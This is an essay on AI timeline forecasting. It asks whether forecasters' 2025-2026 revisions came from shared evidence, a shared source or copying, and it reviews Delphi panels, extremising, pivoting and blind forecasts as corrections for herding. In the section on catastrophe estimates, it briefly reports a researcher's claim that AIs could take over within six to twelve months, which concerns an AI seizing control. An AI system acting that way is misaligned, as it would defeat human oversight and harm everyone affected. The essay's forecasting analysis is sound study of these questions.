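### Evidence, a shared source or copying?

Forecasters could have revised their forecasts together because they saw the same developments, trusted the same source, or copied one another. The first two explanations overlap, since a source such as METR's reports contains evidence. But an error in a single source spreads to everyone who trusts it, while independent observations can expose the error.

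| | Shared evidence | Shared source | Copying one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after the development | Soon after the source publishes | After other people publish their forecasts |
| Size and direction | Depends on what each person expected before | Follows the source, including its mistakes | Towards other people's forecasts |
| Reasons people give | Several kinds of evidence | The same report or data | Other people's opinions, if they admit it |
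| People who don't see the others' forecasts | Move as well | Move only if they use the source | Don't move |

Copying doesn't easily explain how such a movement starts. When forecasters all move the same share of the way towards their group's average, their forecasts become more alike but the average doesn't change, so something from outside has to shift the forecasts earlier or later. If they copy one influential person instead, the average can move, but that person's revisions still need an explanation.

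The revisions of spring 2026 don't fit herding well. Lifland's date for an automated coder was later than Kokotajlo's, so if Kokotajlo had been copying him, Kokotajlo's date would have moved later. Instead, the midpoint between their dates moved about a year and a half earlier, while the gap between them shrank by only about a quarter of a year. They could both have been moving towards the views of researchers at AI companies, but they said they gave those views little weight.

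In 2026, people also gave different kinds of evidence for moving their forecasts earlier. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cited leading AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that he had underestimated AI on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about twenty times as long. One faulty benchmark couldn't explain both the revenue growth and the programming results, so shared evidence is the best explanation for why forecasts moved together in this period.

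Shared evidence explains the 2025 revisions less well. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers, forecast that year's progress. The median forecast was close on most benchmarks, but it put AI companies' annual revenue at $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Neither result is an obvious reason to move to later dates. People who had expected an unusually fast year still had a reason to do so, as did the AI Futures Project, which had found faults in its own model. But the evidence was mixed and nearly all the revisions were in one direction, so copying could explain more of the movement in 2025 than in early 2026.

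The same survey also shows how one source can mislead many people. It gave participants a revenue total of $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was already several months old. The correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was about $16 billion, or 3.4 times the total given, and the same multiple of the correct total would have been about $22 billion. By this estimate, the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from a shared failure to expect such fast growth.

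The November revisions look most like a response to a shared source, because all the reactions cited the same estimate. METR published its report on 5 November, Cotra wrote about it the next day, and the AI Futures Project announced its new dates on the 10th. Copying is harder to rule out when revisions come this close together, because forecasters discuss drafts before they publish and may already have influenced one another by then. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Cotra's post, and the acknowledgements in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* include Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

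They still didn't all reach the same conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but was less sure than the AI Futures Project that progress would then keep accelerating. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before arguing that people were updating too quickly. He pointed out that the report concerns AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think other kinds of work will be the obstacle. Both had read the AI Futures Project's new forecast and said where they disagreed with it, so they weren't simply copying it.

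Some of the November revisions may have been overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why METR's report surprised so many people when Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If people had good reason to believe Anthropic, the direction of their November revisions was predictable in September. They may instead have been waiting for an outsider to check the data, which would be sensible because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But METR also used Anthropic's records, so it reanalyzed much of the same evidence instead of making a new measurement.

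In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were revising their forecasts too much. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The panel offers some support for the shared-evidence explanation, because its experts and superforecasters moved in the same direction as the better-known forecasters of early 2026, and few of them can belong to the small circle that exchanges drafts. But they weren't isolated from that circle, since any of them could read *AI 2027* or look at Metaculus. The panel's two surveys were also about nine months apart, so we can't tell from them whether its members moved down in late 2025 and then up in 2026, as the others did.

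Metaculus doesn't provide a comparison group either, since its members see the community forecast and many probably read the same posts. Knowing who revised first would help, but FutureSearch's four dates don't show the order.

### Did estimates of catastrophe move too?

There are too few repeated estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe to tell whether they moved together. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. But that survey covers only one point in time, and its organisers recruited participants mainly through social media and a newsletter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to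 be positive. Those figures don't measure the probability of catastrophe, because people who expect a good outcome may still see a serious risk of a terrible one.

Some well-known people did become more alarmed in public after METR's report. Mowshowitz describes an interview in which Paul Christiano, one of the most popular names in Clarke's survey, said that AIs could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Christiano's statement did not include a probability that could be compared with an earlier one.

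We also can't work out the missing estimates from people's dates. Suppose Hugo thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100 and a 20% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, for a total risk of 18%. He moves his median arrival date from 2045 to 2030, which raises the chance of arrival by 2100 to 97%. If nothing else changes, the total risk rises only to 19%. But if he also thinks that having less time to prepare raises the 20% to 35%, the total becomes 34%. Lifland and colleagues share that concern, since they believe AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

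## How can platforms and readers correct for copying?

Most people who publish forecasts about AI give a single number without saying how much of it is their own work, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether forecasters copied each other or responded to the same evidence. Platforms can prevent some copying by controlling what members see and when. Readers have to work with numbers already published, and any correction depends on a guess about how the crowd arrived at its forecast.

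### Hiding new forecasts and removing old ones

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction on new questions, which keeps early forecasters from copying it, but anyone who arrives or returns once it is visible can still do so. Members can also choose to keep it hidden, though those who do are probably the least inclined to copy.

To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus by default withdraws each forecast automatically after 10% of the question's life. It emails members a reminder beforehand and lets them change the percentage. But members can reaffirm a forecast by pressing a button, without thinking about the question again. The old opinion then counts as a new forecast and gains influence, because newer forecasts get more weight.

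A fixed time limit removes older forecasts even when nothing has changed. *Kairosis* (2024) combines forecasts using change-point detection, a statistical technique for finding the date when a series of numbers began to behave differently. The method can then give less weight to forecasts from before that date. Like weighting by recency, it can't correct new forecasts that people have copied.

A platform could also ask members to give a reason for each revision, such as a news report, their own research or the community median. It could then publish a second community forecast that leaves out people who said they had moved to the median.

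### Does the Delphi method improve accuracy or only agreement?

An expert panel can collect everyone's answers before showing any of them. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, starts this way and then runs further rounds. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The organisers may also pass on members' reasons, and in some versions members with extreme answers have to justify them. Nobody can copy in the first round, so the panel has a record of what its members thought before they saw each other's answers.

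*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes ten experiments with students in Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. Anonymous feedback usually made the groups' answers more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they were from the truth as well as from the group's median. If they had only been copying the median, their distance from the truth shouldn't have mattered.

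In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reports that answers converge mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy, where it can be checked, improves over the rounds. But a panel can easily converge without becoming more accurate, because its average stays the same when everyone moves halfway towards it. Dropouts between rounds, a problem mentioned in *Forecasting*, can also make a panel seem to agree more. If the member with the highest forecast leaves, the range narrows although nobody has changed their mind.

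Dalkey found that the average error in a panel's first round was closely related to how widely the answers were spread. That spread is therefore worth publishing alongside the final round, because it indicates how wrong the panel might be.

Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments that compared Delphi with other methods.

| Compared with | Delphi did better | Delphi did worse | Tie |
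|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate answers, with no interaction | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than combining separate answers, a result as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. But the count doesn't show how much accuracy improved. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they warn that laboratory versions differ from real Delphi panels in important ways.

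Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe and Wright's count suggests this was too harsh for questions with known answers. But when people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this century, we can check whether a second round brought their answers closer together, though not yet whether it improved them.

Sharing reasons might help people judge whom to follow. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panel members usually give others' opinions too little weight and that detailed reasons are the best clue to who is right. A later experiment by Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, was less encouraging. Participants forecast events such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. They then read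 other people's answers and reasons, always with a two-to-one majority against them, and could change their forecast.

On one question, many more people changed to the wrong answer than to the right one, so persuasive reasons can lead people away from the truth. People who were less confident at first were no more likely to change their minds than confident people. In the example of Ada and Bruno, by contrast, the group improved because the less accurate person was unsure and moved further.

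### Giving two numbers instead of one

People who publish forecasts in articles or conversations can give two numbers, their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, to separate their own work from what they took from others. Clarke recommends saying whose views you follow and how, and asking others to do the same. One of Clarke's sample answers is from someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's Bio Anchors model and got a median of 2030, but hasn't checked all the model's assumptions. Another is from someone who has no view of their own and doesn't know whose to follow.

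When each of the ten oil analysts gave the published estimate a weight of 30%, their average had an error variance of $0.139\sigma^2$. If they instead report their independent impressions and name the published estimate, a reader can average all eleven figures with equal weight and reduce the variance to $0.091\sigma^2$.

It also helps to say exactly how you used someone else's view because, as a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, people use "deference" for several different things. Suppose Jonas thinks a claim is 80% likely and then learns that an expert says 60%. If he moves towards the expert's estimate, he ends up below 80%. But if he treats the expert's 60% as separate evidence for the claim, he multiplies the two odds, $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, and ends up at 86%.

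The main objection to publishing independent impressions is that they are usually less accurate individually. Each oil analyst became more accurate by using the published estimate, so someone who consults only one analyst is better off with the all-things-considered view. An unlabelled impression can also mislead readers who act on it. When Kokotajlo's independent impression was 99% and his all-things-considered view was 90%, a reader who saw only the 99% would have thought he put his chance of being wrong at 1% instead of 10%. Publishing both numbers lets people combine the independent impressions and base decisions on the all-things-considered views.

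Even well-meaning people find it hard to keep their own impressions separate from views they have picked up from others. One commenter said that the two "bleed into each other over time". Friends who have all read the same five essays may honestly report independent impressions and still share the same mistake.

### Moving an average away from 50%

When forecasters have different evidence, the average of their probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. A common correction is extremising, which moves the average $p$ further from 50%:

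$$\hat p = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}, \qquad a > 1 .$$

Extremising multiplies the log-odds of the average forecast by $a$. Suppose Dora and Eli each have an independent Yes signal and both say 70% without hearing each other. Their average is 70%, but their combined evidence supports 84%, which is what extremising with $a = 2$ gives.

If they had both read the same article, 70% would be the right answer and extremising would make it overconfident. The more a crowd's members share information or copy each other, the smaller $a$ should be. If a crowd has counted the same evidence several times, $a$ may need to be below 1, which moves the forecast back towards 50%. A platform can find the value of $a$ that would have worked best on its past questions, but that value may be too high for a new question on which people copy more.

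The formula also assumes that people with no evidence would say 50%, which makes it unsuitable for rare events. Suppose two researchers both start with a 1% chance of some catastrophe, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 3%. Their combined evidence supports an estimate of almost 9%, because each piece roughly triples the odds. Extremising with $a = 2$ would lower the estimate from 3% to 0.1%.

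### Asking people to guess the average

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose a correction that uses evidence about how much information people share. Each person gives a forecast and also guesses the average of everyone else's forecasts. People know what information everybody has but not what others have found out privately, so their guesses stay closer to the shared information than their forecasts do. The difference between the average forecast $\bar f$ and the average guess $\bar g$ therefore shows which way the private information points. *Pivoting* moves the average further in that direction. The most cautious version, called the minimal pivot, is

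$$\bar f + (\bar f - \bar g) = 2\bar f - \bar g .$$

In the earlier example, the public estimate was 40 and the private estimates averaged 60, which was the true value. The average forecast was 50 and the average guess was 45. The minimal pivot gives 55, which cuts the error from 10 to 5.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the ideal correction for a large crowd as

$$\bar f + \frac{1}{pv}(\bar f - \bar g),$$

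where $p$ is the share of people who have private information and $v$ is the weight they should give it. The trouble is that nobody running a survey knows $p$ or $v$. Rilling proposes the *neutral pivot*, which always uses twice the difference, and proves that this is the largest fixed multiple that, on average, never does worse than the plain mean in a large crowd of this kind. The next table compares the methods when everyone has a private estimate and when only half the crowd does.

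| | Everyone has a private estimate | Half the crowd does |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 50 | 45 |
| Average guess of others' forecasts | 45 | 41.25 |
| Minimal pivot | 55 | 48.75 |
| Neutral pivot | 60 | 52.5 |
| Ideal pivot | 60 | 60 |

An analyst who tried to use the ideal pivot on the second crowd but thought only a fifth of its members had private estimates would get 82.5, which is worse than making no correction.

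Rilling tested the neutral pivot on data from twelve experiments. It had a smaller error than the plain mean in all twelve and was the best of the seven methods in eight of them. But most of the experiments were about trivia, biased coins, food prices or calories. The only real forecasts were of college basketball games, where the neutral pivot's error was 3% smaller than the mean's in one set of games and less than 1% smaller in the other.

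Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot worked best on nearly fair coins and less well on heavily biased ones, where extremising should help most. Participants' forecasts and their guesses of others' forecasts were both too close to 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting can't remove an error that affects both equally.

Pivoting also requires the platform to hide the community forecast. Members who can see it will enter it as their guess, which shrinks the correction to almost nothing.

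### Can a reader reverse the lag?

A reader who knows the copying weight $w$ can work out what the evidence supports by adding $w/(1-w)$ times the latest revision to the published forecast. If the airline's forecast rises from 10% to 14% and $w$ is 0.8, the reader adds four times the rise to 14% and gets 30%. No other correction can enlarge a small movement this much, so an accurate value of $w$ is very important. The table shows the errors of a reader who assumes that $w$ is 0.8 and of one who accepts the 14%.

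| Why the forecast rose to 14% | What the evidence supports | Error of a reader who says 30% | Error of a reader who says 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, with $w = 0.8$ | 30% | 0 points | 16 points |
| News, with $w = 0.3$ | 15.7% | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Noise | 10% | 20 | 4 |

If all three explanations were equally likely, reversing the lag would produce an average error of 11 points, compared with seven for accepting the published number. In that case, a reader should average the three levels and forecast about 19%.

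Waiting another week may not show which value of $w$ is right. Suppose the forecast rises again, to 17.2%. That would happen if $w$ were 0.8 and there was no more news, but also if $w$ were 0.3 and further bad news about the airline had raised the level the evidence supports from 15.7% to 18.6%. Any value of $w$ below 1 can fit any chart if the evidence changed in the right way.

Outcomes can help on questions that resolve. If a platform has hundreds of forecasts that recently rose from 10% to 14%, and the events happened 30% of the time, the forecasts were probably lagging. For questions that never resolve, platforms and readers have only the correlation between successive revisions, which is hard to estimate from a few years of data. If 20 quarterly revisions have a correlation of 0.5, the true value of $w$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, even without any noise. For a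 rise from 10% to 14%, the evidence would support a forecast of 14.4% if $w$ is 0.1 and 50% if $w$ is 0.9.

### Measuring how much people copy

Keppo and Satopää estimated how strongly share-price forecasters herd, using a model that allows for trends, seasonal patterns and shocks in share prices, and for partly overlapping information among the forecasters. Share prices suit this method because many people forecast them repeatedly and everyone can later see the actual price. There is no such record of repeated forecasts and known outcomes for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

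Opinion polls have another advantage because statistical theory predicts how large the random differences between them should be. For polls of 1,000 people in an even race, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes a model in which pollsters move their results a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the consensus of other polls, which multiplies these differences by $1 - \lambda$. If the published results have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, pollsters may be moving halfway to the consensus. They may also be weighting their samples in a way that reduces random variation.

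Nobody knows how much independent forecasts of AI catastrophe would vary, so a reader can't tell from close agreement how much people have copied. A platform can find out by experiment, as Estimize did when it hid forecasts from randomly chosen users. Suppose the airline misses its payment and the platform shows last week's 10% to half of the people who are about to forecast for the first time. If the people who see it enter 14% on average and the others enter 30%, the copying weight is

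$$w = \frac{30 - 14}{30 - 10} = 0.8 .$$

This works even if the question never resolves, but it measures only how much people follow the displayed number, not whether following it makes them more accurate. The platform would need newcomers who hadn't seen the number elsewhere, and finding enough of them on a quiet question might take months.

### Who needs to see the forecast?

Metaculus publishes forecasts partly to help people, companies and governments make better decisions, and nobody can use a forecast while it is hidden. How much this matters depends on how long the forecast stays hidden relative to the life of the question. Three days is about a fifth of a two-week question but less than 0.2% of a five-year one.

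Copying can also delay decisions that depend on the forecast. Suppose one of the airline's suppliers will demand cash in advance once the chance of bankruptcy reaches 20%. If forecasters responded fully to the missed payment, the community forecast would be 30% in the first week and the supplier would act at once. With a copying weight of 0.8, the forecast doesn't pass 20% until the fourth week, so the supplier sells on credit for three more weeks.

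A platform can avoid most of this conflict by hiding the number only from people who are about to forecast, while the supplier and other readers still see it. Estimize's switch to blind forecasts followed this principle. Forecasters could get around this rule by logging out, or by entering any number and then revising it. Scoring the first forecast as well as the revision would penalize people for entering an arbitrary number first.

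Hiding the community forecast also prevents people from learning from each other. Omar could have worked out the true rate of inflation by watching how the panel's average moved, and a newcomer who knows little about a question will usually be less accurate without seeing the crowd's forecast. A platform can collect a blind first forecast, let people revise it after seeing the community's, and keep both forecasts, as a Delphi panel does.

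For questions about AI in 2040, a platform could hide the community forecast for one month each year and ask its members for new forecasts during that time. Readers could still use the previous number, and relying on it would be a serious drawback only if there was important news that month.
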